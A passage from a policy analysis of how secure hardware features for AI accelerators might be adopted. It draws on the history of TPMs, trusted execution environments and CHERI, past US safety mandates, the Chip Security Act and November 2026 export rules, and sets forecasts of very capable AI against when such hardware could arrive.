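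Microsoft did the most to change this. From 2016 it required PC makers to ship new Windows 10 models with the newer TPM 2.0 switched on. In November 2020 a Trusted Computing Group official still complained that many businesses were not using the security features in their PCs, according to Global Security Mag's *“Use the security you already bought,” says Trusted Computing Group* (2020). The next year Microsoft released Windows 11, which officially runs only on machines with TPM 2.0. Windows itself uses the chip to protect disk-encryption keys and sign-in codes, so owners have little to set up. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes TPMs as widely used to strengthen disk encryption.

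The requirement was expensive for some owners. More than half of the workstations in a survey of about 30 million Windows devices were ineligible for Windows 11, according to HotHardware's *New Survey Confirms Over Half Of Business PCs Can't Install Windows 11*, although Microsoft's processor rules also excluded many of them. Windows Report's *More workplace PCs are ready to receive Windows 11* covered another survey, which found that companies would have to replace 12% of their PCs outright, mostly because they lacked TPM 2.0. Microsoft gave owners four years before ending regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025.

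The cost would have been far higher if PC makers had not already been fitting TPM 2.0 for five years. This supports the CNAS argument for putting security features into chips well before anyone needs them.

TPMs have had much more success with disk encryption, which protects a computer's owner, than with giving outsiders evidence about the owner, which export controls and treaties would need. In one of the few mass-market examples of the second use, Riot Games requires people who play its video game *Valorant* on Windows 11 to have the TPM switched on, which makes it harder for banned cheaters to come back under a new identity.

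### Trusted execution environments, from phones to GPUs

Trusted execution environments spread first in phones. Arm, the British company whose designs most phones use, introduced its version, TrustZone, in the early 2000s. Phone makers use it to guard payment keys and copy-protected films, but outside developers benefited much less. Tomlinson, Parkin and Shaikh (2022), in *Drivers and barriers for secure hardware adoption across ecosystem stakeholders*, interviewed senior staff at companies that design, buy and certify secure hardware. One recalled that access was once limited to customers who ordered millions of chips, which shut out small firms with good ideas. Another said that developers did not make particularly good use of the protected areas in many Arm chips, partly because they did not understand the programming interfaces.

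Intel brought the idea to PCs in 2015 with SGX, which let any developer create a small protected area called an enclave. Developers had to split their programs into protected and unprotected parts, and few did. In 2018 researchers extracted the keys that SGX used for attestation. Intel dropped SGX from new consumer processors from 2021, so PCs with those processors could not play 4K Blu-ray discs, whose copy protection depended on it. A chipmaker can therefore remove a security feature, and is more likely to do so if few customers use it.

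Adoption on servers has been more promising. AMD and later Intel designed processors that protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. Customers can move existing software into it with few changes. Large cloud companies began renting such machines to customers around 2020 and later added Nvidia GPUs with matching protection.

The best public figures on customers' use of confidential computing come from a July 2025 survey of 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC. Bues (2025), in *Unlocking the Future of Data Security*, reports that 18% of their organisations were using it in production and 57% were testing it. Another 19% planned to deploy it within two years, and 6% had no plans.

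These figures probably overstate use across the economy. An industry group that promotes confidential computing sponsored the survey, and every respondent worked with confidential or regulated data. An organisation that protected only one workload still counted as a production user. If all the organisations were the same size, and the 18% that were production users each protected a tenth of their computing, less than 2% of the total would be protected. Cloud companies do not publish how many of their GPUs run in confidential mode.

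The companies surveyed could already rent the hardware, but 84.5% of respondents named the difficulty of validating attestation, which means checking the evidence the hardware produces, as a barrier. The technology's reputation as a niche product with little proof behind it worried 78%, and a lack of skilled staff worried 75%. Only 21% worried about slower computing.

Even the production users were mostly using the hardware for protection against remote attackers and curious administrators. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read secret keys from protected areas on current Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which its operator always has. Some of the adoption IDC measured would therefore be of little use to a government that distrusts the operator.

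### CHERI's route from laboratory to pilot

CHERI deals with errors in how programs use memory, which Microsoft and others have blamed for about 70% of software vulnerabilities. Suppose a C program reserves 16 bytes for a user's name and an attacker sends 40. An ordinary processor may write the extra 24 bytes over the data next to it in memory, which can let the attacker take control. On a CHERI processor, each pointer (the memory address of a piece of data) also carries the limits of the memory it may access, so the processor stops the program at the seventeenth byte. The program cannot forge these limits, but storing them doubles the size of a pointer from 64 bits to 128.

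The research institute SRI International and the University of Cambridge started the project in September 2010 with US defence funding, according to SRI International's *Crash-Worthy Trustworthy Systems R&D (CTSRD)* (2020). For most of a decade they tested the design in simulation and on reprogrammable chips. In 2019 the British government launched a programme to bring the design to market, providing £70 million and expecting £117 million from industry. Companies eventually committed over £238 million, according to UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025). Arm built an experimental processor, and its Morello boards reached researchers in 2022.

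Money was not the main constraint. The programme's planned funding of £187 million was more than 50 times the 2024 flexHEG funding round, and the programme built nearly everything it set out to. But when it ended in 2025, no product based on the technology was in live use. The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in its standard designs, from which it would spread to the main phone operating systems. UKRI, the government's research funder, now considers that unlikely in the medium term and expects CHERI to be adopted first in small, cheap chips for connected devices.

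The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that adoption was growing but still concentrated in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. The Alliance promotes CHERI, so it had no reason to understate progress. *CHERI Adoption Study* (Finney, April 2026) listed new CHERI chips among the main advances but put silicon first among the obstacles, including the lack of chips that can run Linux.

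### A deadlock between chipmakers, programmers and customers

*CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), which consultants carried out for DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, explains why a working design can still fail to sell. Chipmakers will not produce a processor until it has software, and programmers will not write that software until the processor exists. Customers could break the deadlock by asking for both, but most are unaware of the security risk.

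The consultants identified 394 companies in Britain that might adopt CHERI and interviewed representatives of 18. Their survey received only 22 valid responses, many probably from people who already knew about the technology, so the consultants declined to estimate how widely CHERI was known across the market. The interviews provide better evidence, especially on how long each industry takes to adopt new hardware.

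| Sector | Usual time to adopt new hardware | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple connected devices | 2–3 years | Low profit margins on consumer products |
| Phones | 5–6 years | Huge amounts of existing software; competition for space on the chip |
| Telecoms networks | At least 5 years | Existing equipment has to pay for itself first |
| Defence | At least 5 years | Small orders; few finished products to buy |
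| Cars | 5–8 years | Long design cycles; many layers of suppliers |

Phones are the least likely of these to adopt CHERI, even though people replace them every two or three years. A new high-end phone processor takes 200 to 300 engineer-years to develop, and customers want better cameras and batteries more than memory safety. Frequent replacement of phones or AI accelerators spreads a security feature only if their makers decide to include it.

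Telecoms companies saw more value in CHERI, and one interviewee called it a "game changer". But they have thin margins and find it hard to pass costs on. One told the consultants that "we cannot provide security in a business that doesn't make money".

The British programme tried to break the deadlock by paying for both hardware and software. This worked better for software. The CHERI Alliance describes software as advancing quickly while hardware lags behind. The funding covered prototypes and the work of adapting code, but it didn't bring in a customer willing to order millions of chips.

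### What slowed fifteen defence teams

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) gave each of 15 teams from companies and universities a Morello board and up to a year to move software of their choice onto it. The teams worked on drone controls, a smart camera, a web server and other programs that the armed forces might use. In *Biting the CHERI bullet*, Faily (2025) analysed the teams' final reports and sorted the obstacles they described into six groups.

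| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | One team could not install a Python package because it relied on others that nobody had adapted for the board |
| Scarce knowledge | Guides were out of date, or assumed that readers were already experts |
| Missing tools | One team had to find faults by making its program print messages as it ran |
| Old assumptions in code | A common build tool used pointer size to tell 32-bit from 64-bit machines, and CHERI's longer pointers confused it |
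| Performance | A popular communications framework at times handled 35% less traffic |
| Instability | Processors reset themselves, and drivers crashed the operating system |

Changing the code was easy once a team knew what to change. One team altered 39 lines and added ten in a library of 216,650 lines, about 0.02% of the total. But finding the right lines could take a long time, and many teams had to do less than they had agreed to. AI coding agents can now do much of that searching, so a repeat of the trial would probably go faster.

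Certification may be harder to speed up. Aviation authorities expect the makers of flight software to document its requirements, design and testing. CHERI depends on open-source software whose developers never produced those records, so somebody would have to reconstruct the records or replace the software.

Faily also warns against exaggerating the benefits. By default, CHERI appeared to address only two of the ten most serious types of software weakness on a standard list. Stopping an attack can mean stopping the program, which could be dangerous in an aircraft.

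The study has limits. One person coded all the reports, and Dstl decided against numerical measures because the projects were so different. The Morello board was also experimental, so some of the crashes and slowdowns might disappear in a commercial chip. The shortage of people who understood the technology is more likely to last, since only one of the 15 teams started with extensive CHERI experience.

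### Why companies buy secure hardware at all

Tomlinson and colleagues held 23 interviews with 25 people between April and July 2021. Every participant mentioned regulation, standards or compliance as a reason to adopt secure hardware, and some saw no other significant reason. One said that "unless it's compliance related, it's a nice to have". Another said that sales of hardware security modules, which banks use to protect their cryptographic keys, almost tracked the introduction of new rules.

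Other interviewees gave commercial reasons, such as protecting their reputation, revenue or designs. Protecting designs is close to what AI developers want from secure accelerators. But interviewees struggled to value the benefit. One knew of no reliable way to estimate the cost of a breach, even after it had happened. An AI company deciding whether to buy enclosures has the same difficulty.

The interviewees came mostly from Britain, through two trade associations, and few were in a position like a large AI company's. Their agreement about regulation is still persuasive because it extended from chip designers to the people who use the equipment.

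### Which obstacles AI accelerators share

Of the obstacles to adopting earlier secure hardware, weak demand applies most directly to AI hardware. CHERI still lacks a large customer even though it protects its buyers, which a location check does not do.

The earlier problems with skills and certification apply in part to AI hardware. The biggest cloud companies can hire people who understand attestation, but smaller ones may have the same trouble as the organisations in IDC's survey. AI accelerators do not need aviation certification, but a rival government would want similar evidence about their firmware and drivers. Developers would find it much easier to record that evidence as they work than to reconstruct it years later.

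Old software should be a much smaller problem for secure AI hardware than for CHERI. CHERI changes how a processor handles every pointer, which affects programs at every level. A location check or a firmware licence works underneath the AI software and requires no changes to it. Most existing programs also run under confidential computing on GPUs, although operators have to set it up and may lose some monitoring tools.

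AI hardware also has fewer and larger buyers. The five largest owners could decide whether to adopt security features for most AI computing capacity, while thousands of companies had to decide what to do with their TPMs. Carmakers argue over security parts that cost less than a dollar, because adding ten cents to each of a car's 100 or so electronic controllers adds $10 to every car. A $300 security feature would add only 1% to the price of a $30,000 accelerator.

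Concentration also makes the deadlock easier to break. Google designs its own accelerators, writes much of their software and runs the data centres, so it could adopt a feature without waiting for other companies. DSIT expected integrated companies to have this advantage, but warned that their divisions might still fail to coordinate. But Nvidia could drop a little-used feature as easily as Intel dropped SGX.

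### From installed to activated

The TPM took about eight years to get from its specification to 500 million PCs. Wide use took perhaps another decade, but the exact date is unknown because nobody counted how many TPMs were in use. For the hypothetical accelerator that goes on sale in 2028, the gap between installation and wide use is only about two years. That depends on a rule requiring activation. If owners could decide whether to activate it, the gap could be closer to ten years, judging by the TPM's history.

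Owners who did start using a security chip usually had little choice. Phone buyers use the protected part of the processor whenever they pay with the phone, without knowing it exists. Windows 11 uses the TPM in a similar way. Some of Nvidia's customers likewise have little choice about enrolling in Fleet Intelligence. Companies that had to find, configure and justify a feature on their own mostly did not use it, even when they had already paid for it.

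The easiest functions also come into use first. An owner can turn on encryption without another organisation's help, whereas attestation for export control needs a second organisation to act on the reports. If a future survey found that most GPUs ran in confidential mode, it would show that owners were protecting data, but not that governments were relying on the chips' attestation reports.

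## What legal mandates do to the pace

Companies rarely turn on optional security features, so a government that wants secure AI hardware in wide use may have to require it. Two US government mandates for safety equipment, and a similar mandate that payment companies imposed on shops, eventually brought most or all of the equipment they covered into compliance, much as Windows 11's TPM requirement did. The three mandates took between eight and twelve years, and only one largely met its deadline. The rules the United States is now writing for AI chips have much shorter deadlines, mainly because they do not require new hardware.

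### Trains, aircraft and payment cards

Positive train control uses satellite positioning, radio and onboard computers to stop a train before it passes a red signal or takes a curve too fast. In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress passed a law that required railways to install the system by the end of 2015 on their main passenger lines and on lines carrying the most dangerous chemicals.

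The railways were far from ready. The parts existed, but no supplier sold a system that let one company's locomotives run safely on another company's track, which freight locomotives do every day. The railways also had to find radio spectrum and put up more than 20,000 antenna poles. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission halted construction for about a year while it worked out how to check the poles' effect on historic and tribal sites. The railways also had little reason of their own to hurry, because the Federal Railroad Administration had estimated that the system would cost about 20 times as much as the accidents it prevented.

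In autumn 2015 several railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and hazardous chemicals rather than break the law. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. Only four railways had finished by the end of 2018. The Federal Railroad Administration announced on 29 December 2020 that positive train control was working on all 57,536 required miles of track.

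A mandate in aviation went better. An ADS-B transmitter broadcasts an aircraft's position about once a second, which gives controllers a more precise picture than radar does. In May 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ruled that from 1 January 2020 every aircraft would need one to fly in most busy US airspace. The FAA finished its own network of ground stations in 2014. Many private owners still put off buying a transmitter, partly because cheaper ones kept coming out, and in 2016 the FAA began offering them $500 rebates. It refused to move the date, and the rule came into force on time. Its main concession was to give airlines with older satellite receivers until the end of 2024 to replace them.

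American shops moved to chip cards without a law requiring it. In August 2011, Visa announced that from 1 October 2015 the bank or the shop, whichever had not moved to chips, would bear the loss from a counterfeit card. The other large card networks adopted the same date. Just before the deadline, Visa counted 392,000 places that accepted chip cards, about 8% of American shops. By mid-2019 it counted 3.7 million, or about 80%.

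Some shops had bought terminals with chip readers but kept swiping cards, because payment processors had to certify each combination of terminal and software and the queue lasted months. The card networks gave petrol stations until 2017 because replacing the reader in a pump is expensive, and later postponed that deadline twice.

| Requirement | Adopted | First deadline | Outcome | Years taken | Main cause of delay |
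|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | October 2008 | December 2015 | Complete in December 2020 | 12 | Shared technology and radio sites were not ready |
| ADS-B transmitters | May 2010 | January 2020 | In force on time | 10 | Older satellite receivers, on some airliners only |
| Chip cards in shops | August 2011 | October 2015 | About 80% of shops by mid-2019 | 8 | Certification queue; cost to small shops |
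| Chip cards at petrol pumps | August 2011 | October 2017 | Liability moved in April 2021 | 10 | Cost of new pumps; too few technicians; the pandemic |

### Why the aviation deadline held

Part of the explanation is that the FAA allowed almost ten years. Its rule also required equipment that manufacturers could already build, and the agency finished its own part of the system more than five years before the deadline. An aircraft owner could comply by paying a workshop to fit one box, whereas a railway depended on its competitors, suppliers and the Federal Communications Commission.

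The penalties differed too. The FAA could keep one unequipped aircraft out of busy airspace without much harm to anyone else. Enforcing the train deadline would have stopped a large part of the country's rail traffic, and both the railways and Congress knew that. The card companies let shops keep their old terminals but made them bear the losses from counterfeit cards. If a café expected to lose $50 a year that way and a new terminal cost $400, it made sense to keep the old one, which is one reason adoption in shops slowed well short of 100%.

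A rule requiring new export chips to support location checks would have most of the advantages of the aviation rule. Nvidia already sells capable chips, the seller can comply largely alone, and officials can refuse one shipment without shutting down a data centre. A rule requiring a sealed enclosure for every installed accelerator would be much more like train control. Nobody has a finished product, and the chipmaker and the cloud company would have to cooperate. If most clusters were still unsealed at the deadline, the government would be unlikely to shut them all down.

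A mandate also speeds up adoption in new shipments far more than it speeds up the replacement of chips already in use. Consider the accelerator that goes on sale in January 2030 and reaches 10% of shipments a year later. If it then spread as fast as liquid cooling has, it would reach 90% of shipments in January 2035. A law covering all new sales could bring that forward four years, to January 2031. But if the world's capacity were growing by only 25% a year by then, legacy chips would still take about seven years to fall to 10% of that capacity.

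### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced that May, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. A House committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Representative Bill Huizenga then proposed adding a longer text to the annual defence bill in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

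| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A reliable way to detect diversion, within one year |
| What would satisfy it | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures that verify location | Also on-site audits, or regular confirmation by a US company that controls the chips |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
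| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to modify them | No duty to require a kill switch or a location lock |
| Changes to hardware | Not ruled out | No duty to require location checks that need them |
| Waiver | None | Available if the rules hurt US competitiveness and foreign chips are plentiful, among other conditions |

Neither version requires new silicon in its first stage, since both limit Commerce to techniques that are feasible when the law is enacted. The amendment goes further and allows an exporter to comply without any technical feature, for example by having inspectors regularly count a customer's servers. Commerce could also set different requirements for different countries and companies, and keep a register of each exported chip's location and user. The register would also help with legacy chips, at least those Commerce could trace.

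The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package, and that the Act and two related bills had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Political pressure had also grown quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China led both parties to call for stricter controls. The train-control law similarly arose from a single widely reported disaster.

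If the final Act keeps the June deadlines and becomes law on 31 December 2026, the calendar would be:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 31 December 2028 |
| Any stronger requirement based on that assessment | End of 2030 |

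The 2027 date looks achievable, because audits count as compliance and Nvidia already runs location software on some customers' chips. After its first assessment, Commerce could impose stronger mechanisms by the end of 2030 at the latest, but it might never do so. Three more annual assessments would follow, and the last could lead to requirements as late as the end of 2033. A chipmaker deciding in 2027 whether to put a security circuit into a chip for 2030 would therefore not know whether the law would ever require it.

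### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

The Commerce Department has meanwhile acted against Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad, a practice that location checks cannot prevent. Its Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later, to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

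The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that the site provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power, and linked data centres count as one (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s (cited in The Vanguard USA, 2026). That is less than 1% of the number needed to train a leading system.

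The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs a new authorisation if it later starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from the rule's start, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.

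The lawyers' accounts describe licences, records and checks on who owns each customer. None of these requires a security feature in the chip, so the rule could take effect in three days. Almost at once, Nvidia stopped shipments to four of the five countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, and warned its neocloud customers to limit Chinese clients to 49% of their business.

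The rule may still create some demand for secure hardware. An operator that has to keep a Chinese customer under 750 chips needs a record of who used which machines, and attestation could make that record harder to falsify. But the licence depends on who ultimately owns the customer, which attestation would not show. Operators could also turn Chinese customers away, and many will probably find that cheaper.

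### Export access, government contracts and buyers' demand

A government can also use export rules to encourage firms to add security features. CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise chip firms future access to export markets if they build in a specified set of features. For instance, the government might agree not to extend controls to new countries, or to consider sales to lower-risk Chinese customers that it would normally refuse. CNAS also wanted licences to depend on the device's features, so that a better-protected chip could go to a riskier place. Hackers would first test those features, with rewards for anyone who found a flaw.

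The potential sales are large enough to influence a chip's design. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, which would be worth about $26 billion at $30,000 each. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said that it has halted sales of the main model. The export rule requires the exporter to certify that the buyer has shown adequate security procedures and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance (Federal Register, 2026). Since the government already requires a laboratory test of performance, it could also require one of attestation.

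The Commerce Department has already tried a version of this exchange with data centres. From October 2024, operators that met strict security requirements in advance could receive American chips without a separate licence for each shipment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). Their governments also had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The November 2026 rule abolished the programme (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026) after just over two years, which may be less time than it takes to design a chip.

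The main weakness of export access as a reward is that a chipmaker spends the money years before it gets the access, and an administration angry about smuggling can withdraw the offer in the meantime. The defence package illustrates the risk, since another of its bills, the AI Overwatch Act, aims to block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A promise written into law would be worth more to Nvidia than one that Commerce can cancel. The June amendment takes a small step towards such a promise by asking Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms, but nobody has to adopt the recommendations.

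Government procurement is slower to attract attention but has a decent record of getting equipment built, and it is the main reason FIPS certification matters to chip companies. But requiring agencies to buy hardware doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. In 2007 the Defense Department told its buyers that new computers should contain a TPM wherever one was available, and four years later most of the world's TPMs were still idle. An AI contract could require the supplier to run the government's work in confidential mode and provide attestation reports, which would get the feature used as well as installed. But government work is a small part of the largest cloud companies' business, and they could meet such a contract with a few dedicated clusters.

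Private buyers may be the larger market. The IFP essay lists developers worried about the theft of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data-centre companies that want to prove nobody has tampered with a customer's work, and customers who want to know that they are getting the model they paid for. But IFP doubts that companies will build the strongest protections in time, because none has all the necessary skills, money and incentives. It calls for a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, after which industry would take over. If that programme began in January 2027, it would deliver a mature prototype in January 2030. Any mandate for finished products before then would repeat the mistake Congress made with the railways, which was to set a deadline before the technology was ready.

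### The case against tracking and remote shut-off

Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia as saying that it does not "install secret tracking devices" in its products. Nvidia objects even more strongly to remote shut-off, because one hacker might disable hundreds of thousands of machines in hospitals, banks and power companies. It has pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device for which the US government kept copies of the keys. A researcher soon found a way to use the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the device, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

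Transformer reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips while Congress was considering chip tracking, and that Nvidia fears losing the trust of foreign customers in general. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies asked Congress to order a full review of technical feasibility before passing any legislation. Critics also objected to the 180-day deadline, since a major change to a chip's architecture usually takes two to three years.

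Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, warns that requirements imposed too early could fix weak designs in place. The calendar for the imaginary accelerator shows how long such a mistake might last. Suppose Commerce specified a particular security circuit at the end of 2027. Designers would have just enough time to include it before the freeze in April 2028, and the chip would reach customers in January 2030. If researchers broke the circuit in summer 2030, the company would have missed the freeze for the 2031 chip and possibly for the one after that. With an average working life of five years, half of the chips sold in 2031 would still be running in 2036.

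A bad mandate might also use up the engineering time and goodwill needed for a better one. A chipmaker that has certified one circuit and trained its customers to use it has good reasons to resist replacing it, and officials who have declared exported chips secure may not welcome evidence that they aren't.

### How supporters answer

Most of Nvidia's argument concerns features that the Chip Security Act does not require. A delay-based location check cannot switch a chip off. It also does not reveal the chip's exact position or read its data, as Transformer points out. The June 2026 amendment creates no duty to require a kill switch. The objection about shut-off is a serious one for expiring licences and for enclosures that can block a chip from working, because a flaw in the licensing software would be dangerous however many parties held the keys.

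The argument about feasibility has weakened. Eastland recalls that industry groups had described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now requires some customers to use software that does it. The two-to-three-year figure was a fair objection to a mandate for new circuits, but it was much less relevant to a mandate that existing keys and new firmware could satisfy.

Heim's warning is harder to answer. The best response is to write the law around a result, such as reliable detection of diverted chips, and leave the method open. The June amendment largely does this, and it requires Commerce to look for improvements every year. Nvidia can also easily correct a location check in firmware by sending out a new version. If Commerce ever requires a feature in silicon, a general-purpose security processor would be safer than a circuit built for one rule. The risk of leaving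 the method open is that a loosely written law may produce very little security, since a chipmaker that can comply through annual audits might see no reason to build anything.

IFP also argues that verification would speed the spread of AI. It compares AI today to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant because they could not tell how far a car had been driven. Trade grew once sellers could prove the mileage. Similarly, a hospital might adopt a model sooner if it could check which model was running and where its data went. A government might allow chips into more countries if they came with enforceable limits on their use.

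Odometers are a good comparison partly because sellers learned to wind them back. Congress outlawed the practice in 1972, but US regulators have estimated that buyers still get more than 450,000 cars a year with false readings. Odometers are useful anyway, because most sellers don't cheat. Attestation on today's chips is probably useful to the hospital in a similar way. Exporting advanced chips to a country that might become an enemy requires stronger protection, and IFP's proposal for such exports relies on tamper-proof enclosures.

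The pace also depends on who benefits. Customers gain from proof about their own data and would pay a little for it, but a chip's owner gains nothing from sending a location report to the US government unless it makes chips easier to get. The faster adoption that IFP hopes for therefore depends on whether the features a government requires for export are also ones that paying customers want.

### Chips outside the reach of a US mandate

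The June amendment would not apply to chips inside the United States, where most of the leading systems are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in its sample. If the rest of the world received a quarter of new capacity and only those chips had the feature activated, the insecure share of the world's total could never fall below 75%. That coverage is acceptable for export control, whose purpose is to find out which chips have left for China, but it would be of little use to a treaty, because China would want evidence about American data centres above all.

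Nvidia might put the same firmware on every chip it makes, since maintaining two versions costs money. American owners would then have the feature but no reason to activate it.

Accelerators designed in China raise a more lasting problem. Huawei does not need an American licence to sell its own chips at home, and a US law cannot make it add a location check. If total capacity doubled each year and Chinese designs outside any scheme made up a tenth of new capacity, insecure chips would still make up about 12% of the total after five years, even if every other new chip was secure. Their share would then settle at 10%. The United States and its allies control much of the equipment for making such chips, which gives the United States some influence over how many are made but not over how they are designed.

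Opponents fear that a mandate would increase that tenth. A data-centre company in Indonesia that dislikes reporting to Washington could buy from Huawei, whose chips were well behind Nvidia's in quality and supply when Transformer looked at the question in 2025. As long as that gap is wide, few customers will give up the better chip to avoid a free location check. More might switch to avoid an expiring licence or an enclosure that adds 5% to the price, particularly if Huawei catches up. The waiver in the June amendment is meant for this situation. It would let Commerce drop the rules if enough foreign chips were available to make the rules a burden on American firms, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and figures to justify the decision.

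The waiver protects American sales but would result in no verification. Chinese chips would be covered only if China issued its own mandate or both governments agreed to require comparable equipment. China has shown distrust of security features designed in America, so it would probably insist on using its own processor or inspecting the design of a shared one. Under the fastest American mandate, location checks could be running on most exported Nvidia chips by 2028, but the hardware for a treaty would still depend on a negotiation that has not begun.

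## Whether the hardware would arrive in time

Some forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human researchers as early as 2027, but the strongest security hardware is unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s. Because chipmaking is spreading, governments may also be able to require security features in most of the world's AI chips for only a limited number of years. Location checks in firmware could arrive before such AI and while governments can still require them. Tamper-proof chips would probably arrive after such AI, and might also come too late for governments to require tamper-proofing in most AI chips.

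### When very capable AI might arrive

One of the shortest timelines comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

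Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Three months earlier, the forecasters' own model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a large effect. When they extended recent trends in several ways, they got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These results are less independent than they look, because much of the evidence comes from one company.

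The group's forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A new accelerator takes about three years to develop, so chip designers can't wait for the forecasts to settle.

The blogger thezvi is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a much later date. It was published nine months before the forecasters drew on METR's estimate for Anthropic.

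Past errors are a reason not to rely too heavily on the slow forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters who have just moved their dates much earlier could now make the opposite mistake, so 2027 is better treated as a serious possibility than as a fixed date.

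### How long governments can impose a feature on most chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds a second deadline, because a government can require a security feature in most of the world's chips only while a few firms in a few friendly countries make them. Ansari expects this power to weaken because more countries are learning to make advanced chips, while developers need less computing for a given capability and are getting better at training one model across scattered sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with leading models.

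Ansari puts the window's close at around 2032 in a pessimistic case and around 2036 in an optimistic one, but gives no calculation for either date. The most secure mechanisms would take six to eight years or more from 2026, so they would arrive in 2032 at the earliest.

Sales figures from China allow a rough test of the manufacturing trend. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (The Standard, 2026) cites data from the research firm IDC showing that suppliers shipped about 2 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and the five largest Chinese makers together had 47% of the market. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts the share of all Chinese chips slightly higher.

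Chinese chips make up a much smaller share of the world's new capacity. At that rate, the five makers would ship about 1.9 million accelerators a year, or about 6% of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents added worldwide in 2026, even if every one matched an H100. Huawei's shipments grew at most 1.9-fold in a year, while the capacity added worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold. Huawei's share of new capacity therefore fell, unless each of its chips also improved by about a third.

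Huawei's Eric Xu has said the company lacks the manufacturing capacity to meet demand even in China and does not plan to expand abroad for now, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. It still plans new accelerators for 2027 and 2028.

An American mandate would therefore already miss about half of the accelerators sold in China, but it could still reach most new capacity elsewhere. Based on manufacturing alone, 2032 looks early for a mandate to lose that reach. The sales figures provide little evidence about the other two trends, which could weaken a mandate even if Nvidia kept its lead.

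The Match Act, which Congress may pass with the Chip Security Act, could allow more time for the hardware to arrive. Eastland reports that the act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China after a period of negotiation with allies. But Ansari cites a game-theory model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own industry.

The next table compares both deadlines with the dates for each kind of protection, if work starts in January 2027.

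| Protection | Expected date | By the end of 2028? | By the end of 2032? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | 2027 | Yes | Yes |
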